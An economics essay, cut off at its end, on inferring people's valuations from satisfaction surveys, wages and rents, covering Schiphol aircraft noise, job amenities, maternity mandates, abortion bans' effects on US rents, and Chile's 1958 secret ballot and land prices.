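If the people who settle near the runway are mostly those who hardly notice aircraft, as Rosen's model predicts, their satisfaction is a poor guide to how the noise would affect anyone else. Van Praag and Baarsma reply that such people would gain from the discount and lose nothing, so satisfaction would rise with noise, yet they found that it fell. This rules out a population made up mostly of noise-tolerant people, but a smaller number of them would still make the harm look milder than it is for the average person. *Aircraft Noise, Health, and Residential Sorting* (Boes, Nüesch and Stillman, 2013) studied this problem using two unexpected changes in flight rules around Zurich airport. It found that noise increased sleeping problems and headaches, and that models ignoring who chose to live where substantially underestimated the harm. If the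 same is true around Schiphol, the compensation figures are too low.

Residents may also get used to noise. Respondents' average stay was 13 years, so many had lived with aircraft for a long time, although traffic kept growing. Someone who no longer minds the noise needs no compensation for it now, even if the early years were bad. But someone who has only lowered her idea of the best life possible for her could report the same step of the ladder as before while being worse off. A single survey can't distinguish these cases. Getting used to noise lowers the estimated compensation, but people also get used to money, which raises it. If extra income soon stops raising satisfaction, more of it is needed to offset the same noise.

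The method also assumes that a 7 on the ladder means the same to different people. Van Praag and Baarsma say that nobody can prove or refute this, and that professional survey designers assume it all the time, which is a weak defence. A better defence is that differences in how people use the ladder will bias the result only if they are related to noise, income or the other factors in the equation. Glaeser, Gottlieb and Ziv (2014), in *Unhappy Cities*, partly tested for such differences between American cities, using a survey that interviewed the same people twice, some of whom had moved in between. Comparing each mover's two answers removes any lasting habit of giving high or low scores. The city differences estimated this way had a correlation of 0.69 with those from ordinary comparisons, which suggests that much of the difference between cities is real.

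### Choosing a less satisfying life

Glaeser and colleagues' main finding raises a problem for the Schiphol test. Residents of declining American cities are less satisfied with life than other Americans, yet people continue to move there, and newcomers seem about as unhappy as long-term residents. The newcomers weren't stuck in these cities, and the problems of cities such as Detroit are well known. Glaeser and colleagues suggest that people want other things besides satisfaction, such as raising a family, and will give up some satisfaction for higher pay or cheaper housing. In 1940, incomes were higher in the cities that later declined. Population growth one standard deviation lower after 1950 was associated with $222 more income in 1940, over a tenth of the average. By 2000 the extra pay had disappeared, but housing in these cities was cheaper.

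A family near Schiphol might likewise buy a cheaper house and spend the savings on its children's education. It could be less satisfied than a family on a quiet street and still prefer its own position. The market would then have compensated it in full, although the test would show a residual cost. This could be true of recent buyers, but it doesn't explain the losses of tenants whose controlled rent would have been the same without the noise.

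Researchers have since used life satisfaction to put prices on flood risk, air quality, terrorism and informal care, among other things. These valuations compare the effect of each on satisfaction with the effect of income. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues tested whether people's choices follow the same trade-offs. They gave 2,699 people pairs of options and asked which they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied. Among those who answered both questions, the answers matched 83 percent of the time. One pair offered a job paying 80,000 dollars with seven and a half hours of sleep a night, or one paying 140,000 with six. Among Cornell students who expected a difference in happiness, 23 percent thought the job with more sleep would make them happier but would choose the better-paid one, while 1 percent did the reverse.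 In another group, 11 percent would choose a low rent although they expected a short commute to make them happier, and 5 percent did the reverse.

If money matters more in choices than in satisfaction, valuations based on satisfaction will tend to be higher than those based on choices. Suppose income counts one and a half times as much in people's choices as in their reported satisfaction, and noise counts the same in both. Adjusting for this would lower the compensation from 33.60 euros to about 22. This would be closer to what a resident would pay for quiet, but it would no longer be enough to restore her satisfaction.

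These choices were hypothetical, so the same four economists studied real ones in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014). They surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked hospital training programmes in a national matching system, which gives students good reason to rank truthfully. Compared with the students' predictions of their own well-being, their rankings gave more weight to prestige and to whether a programme suited their partner, and less to social life. Cantril's ladder matched the choices better than a question about happiness, but it still implied different trade-offs. The students made their predictions at nearly the same time as their choices, so the gap can't be due only to their misjudging what would make them happy.

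This doesn't settle whether choices or reported satisfaction should guide policy, and Benjamin and his co-authors take no position. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* proposes using self-reports to describe the states of mind that each option produces, and choices to show which of those states people prefer. Around Schiphol, researchers could ask residents how tired, irritable or content they feel, then use their choices to work out how much each feeling matters to them.

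## Job security, home working and maternity cover in wages

A household under a flight path may pay less for its home, and a worker in an unpleasant job may earn more. Suppose two employers in one town hire people with the same skills. One offers permanent contracts, the other can dismiss staff at a month's notice, and every worker values security at 300 euros a month. If workers can change jobs freely, the second employer has to pay 300 euros a month more or lose its staff. This difference in pay, called a compensating wage differential, equals the value workers place on security. If workers value security differently, it equals the marginal worker's valuation.

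Economists have tested this prediction for decades, with mixed results. *Job Amenities and Earnings Inequality* quotes a 1980 review by Brown, who found support for the theory but also "an uncomfortable number of exceptions". Better jobs often pay more. Mas (2025) reports in *Non-Wage Amenities* that in every study he knows of, employers that pay well also tend to offer better conditions.

### Why bad jobs can pay badly

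Skill partly explains this. Employers have to offer skilled workers better jobs overall, and these workers usually want some of the improvement as pay and some as better conditions. An analyst who compares them with less skilled workers will therefore find that good conditions go with high pay. Adjusting for education and experience helps, but employers also reward abilities that surveys don't record.

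The wage gap can vanish even among equally skilled workers if jobs are hard to find. Workers hear of only a few vacancies at a time, and a better offer may take years to arrive. Economists call these obstacles search frictions. Suppose both employers in the example pay 2,300 euros. The secure job is then worth 2,600 euros to a worker and the insecure one 2,300. Workers in the insecure jobs would like to move, but few get the chance. An analyst who compares wages will conclude that security is worth nothing to workers. If the secure employer paid 2,400, the analyst would conclude that workers dislike security.

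Mas explains why employers offer jobs of different value, using a model that Hwang, Mortensen and Reed published in 1998. The value of a job to a worker is V = w + h(a), where w is the wage and h(a) is what the amenity a is worth to her. The employer's profit is

(p − w − ca) × m(V)

where p is revenue per worker, c is the cost of one unit of the amenity, and m(V) is the number of workers the employer attracts, which rises with V. The cheapest way to reach any given V is to provide the amenity until one more unit costs as much as workers value it, and to make up the rest in wages. Among jobs with the same V, an extra euro's worth of amenity therefore means a euro less in pay, as the theory of compensating differentials predicts.

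But V differs between employers. If they all offered the same value, any one of them could add a euro and attract workers from the others, so employers end up making different offers. The cost of providing security also differs. An employer with steady orders can provide it cheaply, so it makes more profit on each worker, gains more from attracting staff and offers them a better job overall. Its wage may be lower than, equal to or higher than the wage at an employer whose jobs are insecure. Rent-sharing, in which profitable employers pass on some of their profit to staff, has a similar effect.

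### Job security in eight European countries

Bonhomme and Jolivet (2009), in *The pervasive absence of compensating differentials*, estimated a job search model on surveys that followed workers in eight European countries. Besides the wage, the model includes five job characteristics, among them job security and the type of work. They inferred workers' preferences from job changes rather than wage gaps. If a worker gives up an insecure job at 2,300 euros a month for a secure one at 2,100, and the jobs are otherwise alike, security is worth at least 200 euros a month to her. Such surveys rarely record the offers people refuse, so Bonhomme and Jolivet also had to estimate how often offers arrive and what they contain.

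This inference works only for voluntary moves. Someone whose employer is about to close may accept a job that is worse in every respect, and an analyst who treats her move as a free choice will think she likes whatever the new job offers. Bonhomme and Jolivet therefore allow for "reallocation shocks", which force a worker to leave her job for whatever alternative is available.

They found strong preferences for amenities, especially job security, but no significant wage differences to match. In simulations with the model, compensating differentials appeared only when search frictions were extremely low. The researchers could not directly observe which job moves were voluntary, so the simulations depend on the model's account of this. Still, as the two-employer example would lead one to expect, comparing wages failed to detect a preference that could be inferred from job changes.

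### Home working in an experiment and in wage data

Mas and Pallais (2017), in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, avoided the problem of unobserved offers by making the offers themselves. They advertised for telephone interviewers in 68 American metropolitan areas and asked about 7,000 applicants to choose between two job descriptions. One was a 9-to-5, Monday-to-Friday office job, and the other had a different arrangement, such as working from home or a schedule set by the employer at short notice. Mas and Pallais randomised both the alternative arrangement and the pay gap between the two jobs. An applicant chooses home working if it is worth more to her than the pay she gives up, so the share who choose it at each pay gap shows how applicants' valuations of home working are distributed.

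The average applicant would give up 8 percent of pay for the option to work from home, and 20 percent to avoid a schedule set by the employer. Almost 40 percent would refuse such a schedule even for 25 percent more pay, mainly because they disliked evening and weekend work. Most would give up no pay to set their own hours. People made these choices while applying for work, but the choices were not quite real because the researchers did not tell applicants whether both jobs existed. A nationally representative survey gave similar values.

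About a quarter of applicants paid no attention to the descriptions, and Mas and Pallais corrected for this. If inattentive applicants choose each job half the time, and 20 percent of all applicants choose some unpopular arrangement, then inattentive applicants account for 12.5 of those 20 percentage points. The share among attentive applicants is only 10 percent. Mas and Pallais could estimate the inattention rate because they had included placebo tests, which an analyst of ordinary wage data does not have.

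Mas and Pallais then ran the conventional regression on about 27,000 American workers surveyed in 2001 and 2004. Compared with others with similar education, age and hours, people with a formal home-working arrangement earned about 10 percent more, and people whose schedules changed irregularly earned about 8 percent less. If these gaps measured preferences, workers would dislike working from home and enjoy irregular shifts.

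### How an omitted attribute reverses the sign

Mas uses the formula for omitted-variable bias to explain the home-working result. Suppose a worker's log pay is

log pay = vH + q + rt + chance

where H is 1 if she works from home and 0 if she doesn't, q is her skill, and t is the log of her employer's productivity. The number v is the pure compensating differential, which Mas sets at −0.08 to match the experiment. The number r measures rent-sharing, and studies suggest that it is about 0.1. Averaging over home workers and over everyone else, and subtracting, gives

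observed gap = v + (difference in average q) + rD

where D is the difference in average t. An analyst who observes neither skill nor productivity will attribute the whole gap to home working.

The skill difference has two parts. Productive employers tend to recruit skilled people, which adds kD, and Mas takes k = 0.86 from a study of American workers. Among people at equally productive employers, however, the less productive ones are more likely to choose home working, as Emanuel and Harrington found in 2024. Call this part g, which is negative. Then

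observed gap = v + g + (k + r)D

0.10 = −0.08 + g + 0.96D

Because g is negative, D must be more than 0.18 / 0.96, or about 0.19. Employers with home-working jobs must therefore be at least 21 percent more productive than the others. Home working itself is unlikely to raise productivity that much, so Mas concludes that these jobs differ in other ways that the data omit. He gives the example of autonomy, since jobs that let people decide how to do their work may both pay more and be easier to do from home. Any feature that tends to accompany a valued one, such as the length of a chatbot's answer, can mislead in this way.

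The calculation is rough, partly because the 10 percent premium allows for education and age while the figure for k does not. The compensating differential should also reflect the marginal worker rather than the average one. About a tenth of hourly workers had home-working arrangements, and in the experiment the tenth of applicants who valued home working most would give up at least 21 percent of their pay for it. If those people held the home-working jobs, v would be about −0.21, and the productivity gap would have to be at least 38 percent.

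Rent-sharing (rD) accounts for only about 0.02 of the 0.18 that the formula has to explain, and the recruitment of skilled workers (kD) accounts for the other 0.16. A study that followed the same people from job to job would remove differences in skill, so on these figures it should find that home working lowers pay by about 6 percent. Yet Mas says such studies have also struggled to find sensible compensating differentials, so employers must differ in pay and conditions by more than this calculation allows.

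### Judging employers by who moves to them

Mas names dignity at work and a hostile workplace climate as omitted attributes, and recent studies by Dube, Naidu and Reich and by Collis and Van Effenterre found that these matter a great deal to workers. Payroll records contain nothing about either. If employers that treat people with respect also pay them well, a regression would misestimate how much workers value respect, even if respect were measured perfectly.

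Sorkin (2017), in *Ranking Firms Using Revealed Preference*, looked at where people went when they changed jobs instead of measuring the jobs' attributes. He used unemployment insurance records from 27 American states between 2000 and 2008, covering about half a million employers. Among moves straight from one employer to another, 37 percent brought lower earnings, and about 40 percent were to an employer that generally paid less for the same worker. People who moved to lower-paying employers didn't get faster raises there, so they were not simply accepting lower pay at first in return for higher pay later.

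Sorkin's method starts from the logit choice model. Suppose workers at employer A get as many offers from B as workers at B get from A, and 60 move from B to A while 30 move from A to B. In the model, the ratio of the two flows equals exp(U(A)) / exp(U(B)), so A is worth ln 2, or about 0.69, more than B. If B pays more, A must offer something else that workers want. Most pairs of employers exchange no workers, so Sorkin estimated all the values at once, using a relative of PageRank, the algorithm that Bell and colleagues applied to migration. He also adjusted for employers' size, how many offers they made, and whether a worker had probably been laid off.

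He credits better conditions for only 40 percent of the moves to lower-paying employers, or about 16 percent of all direct moves. He attributes the rest to layoffs and personal circumstances. Even so, he estimates that compensating differentials explain over half of the variation in pay that comes from differences between employers. Conditions are good relative to pay in education, and bad relative to pay in mining and manufacturing.

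The records do not include hours or benefits, so a move to a shorter working week looks like a pay cut in exchange for a better job. Sorkin checked this by sector and found that hours explained about 15 percent of the compensating differentials. More fundamentally, his method detects only conditions that offset lower pay, because an employer that offers both high pay and good conditions just looks like a good employer. His result is therefore compatible with Bonhomme and Jolivet's. Employers can differ a great deal in how they divide a job's value between pay and conditions, while the best employers offer more of both, which hides the price of any one amenity.

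### What wage regressions can still recover

Mas thinks hedonic wage studies have generally failed to give reliable estimates of what workers want. In his view, an important reason is that the labour market is not competitive enough for the theory to hold. He is much more optimistic about studying choices directly, as in his own experiment.

The apparent exception is the risk of death at work. Regulators use wage studies to value safety, and the published estimates agree fairly well. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $9.6 million in 2015, based mainly on such studies. Mas thinks the estimates agree largely because researchers and journals favour results that look reasonable. In 2003, Black, Galdo and Liu tried many specifications on three data sets for the US Environmental Protection Agency. Small changes in the specification changed the estimates a lot, and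 many estimates implied that workers would pay to face more danger.

Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, also describes persistent credibility problems but sees progress in data that link workers to employers and in nearly random changes to working conditions. Lavetti and Schmutte (2018), in *Estimating Compensating Wage Differentials with Endogenous Job Mobility*, used records of all jobs in Brazil from 2003 to 2010. The table gives the change in log wages associated with one more death a year per 1,000 full-time workers.

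| What the regression adjusts for | Change in log wage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.18 |
| Education, experience, race, occupation and industry | 0.279 |
| The same, and each worker's lasting characteristics | 0.037 |
| Worker, employer and the match between them | 0.17 |

The first adjustment raises the estimate, as expected, because less skilled people do more dangerous work. Adjusting further for skill should raise it again, but instead the estimate falls almost to zero. Lavetti and Schmutte explain this with a job ladder, in which people start in jobs that are dangerous, unpleasant and badly paid, and move up to jobs that are better in every way. As a worker moves up, her pay rises and her risk falls, and a regression that follows her over time attributes the raise to the added safety. Adjusting for the employer removes most of this effect. In the last row, a job with one more death per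 10,000 workers pays about 1.7 percent more.

This suggests that a good enough data set may be able to recover the price of risk. But the method needs risk to vary between jobs at the same employer, as it does between a building firm's roofers and clerks, so it would not work for a hostile climate that affects everyone there. Mas adds that even an unbiased estimate gives the market's trade-off, which mixes workers' preferences with employers' costs.

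Sudden changes in working conditions give another way to look for compensating differentials, though Mas finds few such studies. Wissmann (2022) found that after a ban on indoor smoking in Germany, daily earnings in bars and restaurants fell by 2.5 percent among people in "mini-jobs", which are small, often temporary jobs with capped pay. Pay in these jobs adjusts easily and leaves little room for rent-sharing, so the result fits the theory well. Studies of randomised safety inspections in the United States gave less consistent results. One found fewer injuries and no clear change in payroll, while another found that wages fell by 2 to 3 percent, though employers may simply have passed on the cost of the repairs.

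### Maternity cover required by law

In the mid-1970s, American employers' health insurance often covered childbirth less fully than other conditions. About 20 percent of insured women aged 20 to 40 had no maternity cover, and another 30 percent had worse cover for childbirth than for comparable treatment. Between 1975 and 1979, 23 states passed laws against this, and in October 1978 Congress passed the Pregnancy Discrimination Act, which applied nationwide. Gruber used these laws to find out who paid for the better cover (*The Incidence of Mandated Maternity Benefits*, 1994). The laws changed the benefit at good and bad employers alike, so he did not have to compare one kind of employer with another.

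Gruber began with Illinois, New Jersey and New York, where laws took effect between July 1976 and January 1977, and compared wages in 1974 and 1975 with wages in 1977 and 1978. The real wages of married women aged 20 to 40 fell by 3.4 percent in these states and rose by 2.8 percent in five nearby or similar states without such laws, a difference of 6.2 percentage points. Because the three states' economies might have been doing worse in general, he made the same comparison for people whose insurance the laws did not make more expensive: everyone over 40 and single men aged 20 to 40. Their wages fell by 0.8 percent relative to the other states. Subtracting this leaves a fall of 5.4 percent for the married women, or 4.3 percent after adjusting for education, industry and other characteristics.

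The cost to employers of extending maternity cover ranged from 0.9 percent of earnings for single women in their thirties to 4.6 percent for women in their twenties with family policies. After allowing for people without insurance at work, Gruber put the average cost at 1.9 percent of wages. For many women, the fall in wages was larger than the cost. To estimate the relationship more closely, he predicted the cost of covering each worker, including married men whose policies covered their wives, and calculated what share of it came out of wages. He then did the same for the federal law, comparing 28 states that had no such law of their own with the 12 that already did.

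| How cost enters the calculation | State laws | Federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Per hour worked | 214% | 59% |
| Per week | 109% | 90% |
| Per week, full-time workers only | 156% | 75% |

Gruber concludes that wages fell by about the full cost of the maternity cover. The estimates centre roughly on that figure but are imprecise. The 214 percent estimate, for example, is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 65 to 360 percent.

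### Why a full wage offset does not measure value

If women valued the cover at exactly what it cost, their wages would fall by that amount and nobody would want to work more or less than before. But the reverse doesn't follow. Let d be the percentage by which employers cut the amount of labour they hire when it becomes 1 percent more expensive, and s the percentage by which women offer more work when a job becomes 1 percent more rewarding. Let α be the value of the cover to them for each dollar it costs. If wages adjust freely,

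fall in pay per dollar of cost = (d + αs) / (d + s)

Mas gives this result in slightly different notation, and it comes from earlier work by Gruber and Krueger. Pay falls by the full dollar when α is 1. It also falls by the full dollar when s is 0, even if the cover is worthless to the women, because they work just as much whatever the job is worth to them. With d at 1 and s at 0.2, a worthless benefit would lower pay by 83 percent of its cost, well within the range of Gruber's estimates. If women's supply of work were as responsive as employers' demand, the figure would be only 50 percent, and a full offset would be better evidence that the women valued the cover.

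Gruber's other evidence is that the amount of work hardly changed. Among married women in the three states, hours rose by 4.9 percent and employment fell slightly, so total work rose by about 1.4 percent. But even in the example with a worthless benefit, employers would bear only 17 percent of a cost equal to 1.9 percent of wages, and work would fall by about 0.3 percent, which is too small a change for Gruber's estimates to detect. For single women, he estimated a fall of about 6 percent.

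Wages before the laws were no better a guide to how much women valued maternity cover. If women valued it at its cost, employers could have offered it voluntarily and paid less. Gruber argues that many didn't because of adverse selection: an employer that voluntarily offers good cover attracts people who expect to use it, and its premiums rise. The fall in pay also doesn't show what any individual woman would have given up, because it is an average for a group that included women who wanted several children and women who wanted none.

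Even if pay had not fallen, the women might still have valued the cover, since equal pay laws, union rules and the minimum wage can all prevent an employer from cutting one group's pay.

### Re-examining the maternity laws

Gardecki (1997), in *The Labor Market Effects of Maternity Mandates*, reworked Gruber's study using data and programs he gave her. Gruber had classified states by whether they had changed their insurance laws. Gardecki pointed out that some states had also required employers, under employment law, to treat pregnancy like any other temporary disability. Connecticut and Massachusetts, two of Gruber's comparison states, had done so by 1973. Enforcement was patchy, but the comparison states were still more exposed to such rules than his design allowed. When she reclassified the states, too few remained to repeat his study of the state laws.

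She replicated Gruber's study of the federal law and estimated that married women's wages fell by 2.4 percent, compared with his 2.1 percent. Her estimate was less precise, and she found weak evidence that employment fell by about 2 percentage points. In a separate analysis of the state employment rules, she found that wages fell by about 4 percent with no change in the total amount of work, much as he had.

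Gardecki's own analysis of the federal law gave a different result. Wages hardly changed, but women worked about 7 percent fewer weeks a year, and their employment fell by nearly 3 percentage points. She suggests that states where people valued maternity cover had already required it, so the federal law mainly affected women who valued it less. As evidence, she notes that most of the states that acted early had also passed other laws favourable to women, unlike most of the late ones.

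A low valuation alone would not explain this result, because with d at 1 and s at 0.2, wages would fall by most of the cost of the cover even if women thought it worthless. For wages not to fall at all, something would have to stop employers from cutting them, which Gardecki also considers possible, or women would have to be very ready to stop working if their pay fell. But she estimates that wages fell by 0.7 percent, with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, so a fall of 2 percent, about the full cost of the cover, is well within the margin of error.

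## Abortion bans and American rents

Economists can compare rents before and after a law changes, as Gruber did with wages when states passed maternity laws. On 24 June 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the US Supreme Court ended nearly fifty years of federal protection for abortion. Thirteen states, including Texas, Tennessee and Missouri, banned almost all abortions immediately or soon afterwards. Dench, Lifchez and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Market Value of Reproductive Rights* that the bans lowered rents by an average of 2.2 percent from July 2022 to June 2025, and by 4.0 percent in the final year.

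On a rent of 1,500 dollars a month, 4 percent is 60 dollars. Some people dislike the bans and others welcome them, and most people on both sides have stayed where they are, so we can't assume that access to abortion is worth 60 dollars a month to a typical tenant.

### Choosing the comparison

The researchers compared the thirteen states with 24 others and the District of Columbia, which protected abortion or continued to allow it until about the point when a fetus could survive outside the womb. They left out states with intermediate laws. According to the researchers' own summary, EconoFact's *Do State Abortion Bans Affect Housing Markets?* (2026), rents and home values come from county indices published by the property website Zillow, and vacancy rates come from a Census Bureau survey of large metropolitan areas. The researchers averaged each measure over the twelve months from July to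 June to smooth out short-term swings.

Gruber's basic comparison, known as difference-in-differences, would work here only if rents in the ban states and the comparison states would have moved in parallel without the bans. *Synthetic Difference in Differences* (Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method that makes this more plausible by giving some comparison places more weight than others. Suppose rents in a ban state rose by 2 percent a year before 2022, while rents in two comparison states rose by 1 and 4 percent. With weights of two-thirds and one-third, the comparison states' average also rises by 2 percent a year. If rents in the ban state then rise by only 1 percent while rents in the comparison states keep rising at the same rates, the estimated effect is −1 percent. A plain average of the comparison states would have given −1.5 percent.

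The method also gives more weight to the earlier periods that best predict later outcomes in the comparison places, so an odd year such as 2020 may have little influence. Such weighting can change the estimate a lot. When Arkhangelsky and colleagues studied California's 1989 cigarette tax increase, they estimated that it cut sales by 13.4 packs per person a year, while ordinary difference-in-differences gave 27.4.

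Dench and colleagues found that the bans also raised rental vacancy rates, by 1.1 percentage points on average and 1.8 points in the last year. EconoFact gives the typical range as 5 to 7 percent. Home values also seem to have fallen, but those estimates are less precise than the ones for rents. EconoFact suggests that renters responded sooner because moving costs them less. But house prices should also reflect the rents buyers expect in the future, so if buyers had foreseen a widening gap in rents, prices would have fallen early and by more than rents did. Perhaps buyers didn't foresee it, or thought the bans might not last.

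### Who moved

The same four economists had already used this method to study migration in *Are People Fleeing States with Abortion Bans?* (Dench, Lifchez and colleagues, 2025). They counted requests to the US Postal Service to forward mail to a new address, and estimated that in the year after Dobbs the bans caused states to lose 4.3 residents per 10,000 each quarter (95 percent confidence interval 0.7 to 7.9). That is about 128,700 people across the thirteen states. Essentially all of the effect came from permanent moves. When the researchers left out one state at a time, the estimate stayed between 3.5 and 4.9.

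The effect was larger for people who moved on their own (15.5 per 10,000 non-family households each quarter) than for families (6.3 per 10,000). It also grew faster for the first group, from about 7 per 10,000 in each of the first two quarters to 27 in the fourth. The researchers suggest that this reflects young adults, who move more easily and are less likely to support bans. Both estimates have wide margins of error, so the true difference could be much smaller.

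People say they would respond to abortion bans far more strongly than they appear to. In a 2024 survey of Americans aged 18 to 34, 62 percent said they would definitely or probably not live in a state that banned abortion. Bans led to an estimated loss of about 17 residents of all ages per 10,000 in the first year. Moving is expensive, as in the studies of clean air, and survey respondents could give their answer without doing it.

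### New apartments and the end of the pandemic boom

EconoFact interprets lower rents and more empty homes as a sign of weaker demand, but a burst of building would also produce both. *Ten Takeaways from the 2026 State of the Nation's Housing* (Harvard Joint Center for Housing Studies, 2026) describes a wave of apartment construction since 2022. Since 2021, the apartment vacancy rate has risen by 5 percentage points in Austin, Texas (a ban state), where developers built a lot, and by 0.5 points in Chicago, Illinois (a comparison state), where they built less.

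Matching places on their past rents doesn't remove this problem. Rents might rise equally fast in two cities during the pandemic, but developers will build more in the city with plenty of land and loose planning rules. The new apartments take a couple of years to open, so the cities' rents diverge only later. EconoFact reports that the findings hold after allowing for changes in supply, which makes it less likely that building explains the whole effect.

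The outflow of residents is better evidence of weaker demand, because new apartments should attract people. But the estimated outflow may be too small to explain the rise in vacancies. If it had continued at its latest rate of 4.9 per 10,000 a quarter, the ban states would have lost just under 0.6 percent of their residents by June 2025. Since about a third of American households rent, that would have emptied about 1.7 percent of rented homes if everyone who left was a renter, close to the estimated 1.8-point rise in vacancies. If renters and owners left at the same rate, it would have emptied only 0.6 percent. The true loss could be larger, because the postal data miss people who don't file a request and the outflow may have kept growing.

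The migration result may also reflect the South losing its pandemic appeal. Many Americans moved south during the pandemic, and by early 2021, more than a year before Dobbs, outflows from the future ban states had begun to rise towards those of the comparison states. The weighted comparison group matches the ban states' trend up to Dobbs, but nobody can observe whether the reversal would have sped up without Dobbs. Dench and colleagues also studied 13 states that restricted or threatened abortion without an immediate total ban, including Florida, Georgia and the Carolinas. The estimated loss there was 3.9 residents per 10,000, nearly as large as in the ban states, though not statistically significant. They see this as suggestive evidence that lesser restrictions also drive people away, but a decline in the South's pandemic appeal could produce the same result.

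Other changes could have widened the gap in rents. FloorDaily, in *Lack of Affordability & Economic Uncertainty Continue to Challenge Housing Market*, reports that a fall in interstate moves has slowed population growth in Texas and stemmed losses in California and Illinois. Macias (2026), in *Biden-era illegal immigration drove up housing costs, Fed economists find*, describes a Federal Reserve working paper that found unauthorised immigration raised rents by 1.4 percent. If more of these immigrants settled in the comparison states, some of the gap would be due to immigration rather than abortion bans.

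Evidence from the bond market makes it harder to dismiss the bans as a cause. *Roe v. Rates* (Lu and Ye, 2024) examines the interest rates that investors demand on bonds issued by states, cities and school districts. In the six months after a ban took effect, these rates rose by 0.063 percentage points relative to states where existing laws protected abortion. The result held when Lu and Ye accounted for state tax cuts and elections for governor. The rise was 0.093 points in counties where residents were more accepting of abortion, and much smaller elsewhere. New apartments are unlikely to explain a rise that came within months and varied with local opinion. But bond rates reflect what investors expect to happen to local businesses and tax revenue, so they don't measure how much residents would pay for access to abortion.

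The bans probably made these states less attractive to people deciding where to live. The size of the effect on rents is less certain. The 4.0 percent estimate is especially uncertain because it comes from a period of heavy apartment building and the migration estimates stop in June 2023. People who leave may also push up rents in the comparison states, which would make the measured gap larger than the fall in rents in the ban states.

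The Center for Reproductive Rights, which campaigns for legal abortion, helped to fund the migration study. Common Dreams reports that the researchers adapted the housing paper from one they had prepared for the Center. Lamb (2026), in *Abortion Supporters Focus On Economics, Not Morality*, complains that a news report on the findings left out the funding. The funding is a good reason to want other economists to repeat the work. The method calculates its weights from the data, which limits the researchers' discretion, but they still decided which states to compare.

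### When a fifth of households care

Even if the bans caused the whole 4 percent fall in rents, that figure need not equal the average value of access. Suppose 1,000 households rent flats in a state that bans abortion. Living where abortion is legal is worth 200 dollars a month to 200 of them, and the other 800 are indifferent, so the average value is 40 dollars. Rents in other states stay the same, and nobody moves in from them. For every 20 dollars by which local rents fall, owners take 50 flats off the rental market, for example by selling them to people who will live in them.

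Few households can leave immediately. If 50 of the 200 reach the end of a lease or find a job elsewhere each year, rents will be 20 dollars lower after one year, 40 after two, 60 after three and 80 after four. The fall grows from half the average value to twice that value, although nobody has changed their mind about abortion. As with the price of clean air, a growing effect like the one Dench and colleagues found need not mean that people have come to care more.

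The eventual fall depends on how owners respond and on who is willing to take the empty flats.

| Assumption | Eventual fall in monthly rent |
|---|---|
| Owners withdraw 50 flats for every 20 dollars | $80 |
| Owners withdraw 50 flats for every 5 dollars | $20 |
| Owners keep every flat on the market | $200 |
| Indifferent households from other states can move in freely | $0 |

If owners keep every flat on the market, they can fill them all only by persuading some of the 200 households to stay, which takes a discount of 200 dollars. If indifferent households can move in freely, they will fill the empty flats as soon as rents dip, so rents will barely fall. In both cases the rent depends on the marginal household rather than the average value, which is 40 dollars throughout.

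The same fall in rents can also come from different values. Rents would drop by 60 dollars if all 1,000 households valued access at 60 dollars and could move freely, and they also drop by 60 dollars in the third year of the first case, where most households don't care about access at all. An economist who saw only the rents could not tell these two cases apart. Data on who moves would help, since only a fifth of households would ever leave in the first case, while all are equally ready to leave if they share the same value.

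Studies of schools have found a similar gap between price changes and what people would pay. In *Do "Capitalization Effects" for Public Goods Reveal the Public's Willingness to Pay?*, Kuminoff and Pope argue that the gap arises when buyers and sellers differ. They found that changes in house prices in five metropolitan areas understated parents' willingness to pay for better schools by as much as 75 percent.

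### Values that cancel out

Most people prefer clean air to dirty air, but many people want abortion to be legal and many others want it banned. Suppose 200 households in other states would pay 200 dollars a month to live under a ban, and can move freely. They will take the flats that the first 200 households leave, and rents won't fall. An analyst would see the same rents if nobody cared about abortion. Averaging raters' scores for a chatbot's answers can hide disagreement in the same way.

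So the estimated 2.2 percent is a net effect, in which demand from people who prefer to live under a ban offsets some of the demand lost from people who want access. It isn't weighted by the size of the two groups or by how strongly they feel. In a Pew Research Center survey that Dench and colleagues cite, 23 percent of Americans aged 18 to 29 said abortion should be illegal in all or most cases, compared with at least 37 percent in older age groups. Because young adults move more, their views probably affect rents out of proportion to their numbers. A retired couple in Tennessee who welcome the ban gain from it without moving, and a couple next door who deplore it may stay for the sake of their grandchildren, in which case neither couple's view affects the rent.

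Lu and Ye also studied earlier laws that imposed strict requirements on abortion clinics, and found that states which passed them lost migrants mainly because fewer people moved in. Part of the fall in rents may reflect the value people place on something other than access to abortion. Jason Lindo, one of the economists behind the housing study, told a news outlet that the effects might come from what bans "signal more broadly", including how a state treats women.

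The Center for Reproductive Rights, in *New Storytelling Series Reveals How Abortion Bans are Driving Families*, uses the finding to argue that bans make states less competitive. Lamb responds to it in the anti-abortion *Human Life Review* by saying that no economic calculation can take away the worth of unborn children. Someone who regards abortion as a woman's right could have said much the same about that right if rents in the ban states had risen.

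## The secret ballot and land prices in Chile

In the Chilean countryside of the 1950s, a permanent farm worker, or inquilino, lived with his family on his landlord's estate, often in a job passed from father to son. He usually voted as his landlord wished. On 31 May 1958, a new law made the ballot secret. Over the next two and a half years, asking prices for farmland averaged 36 percent lower than before, adjusted for inflation. Baland and Robinson (2011), in *The Political Value of Land*, argue that the reform helped to cause the fall, because buyers had been paying for the workers' votes as well as the land. If they are correct, giving workers a right lowered land prices, just as taking a right away probably lowered rents under the American abortion bans.

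### How landlords controlled votes

Before 1958 each party issued its own ballot papers. A voter had to ask for the paper of the party he wanted, so others could easily find out how he voted. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) describes how landlords used this. Only literate people could vote, so large landlords taught their workers to sign their names and registered them. On election day the landlords went to the polls with them and often handed them the ballot papers. A worker who disobeyed could lose his home as well as his job. The alternatives were migrant labour or the nitrate fields of the northern desert, and most inquilino families thought they were better off on the estate.

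The new law replaced the parties' own ballots with a single official ballot that listed every party. In municipalities with an above-median ratio of inquilinos to registered voters, the right-wing parties' share of the vote fell from 49 percent in 1957 to 19 percent in 1965. In the other municipalities, it fell from 32 to 16 percent. The right lost support in both groups, but the gap between them shrank from 17 percentage points to 3, as one would expect if landlords had lost control of their workers' votes.

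### What a landlord could sell

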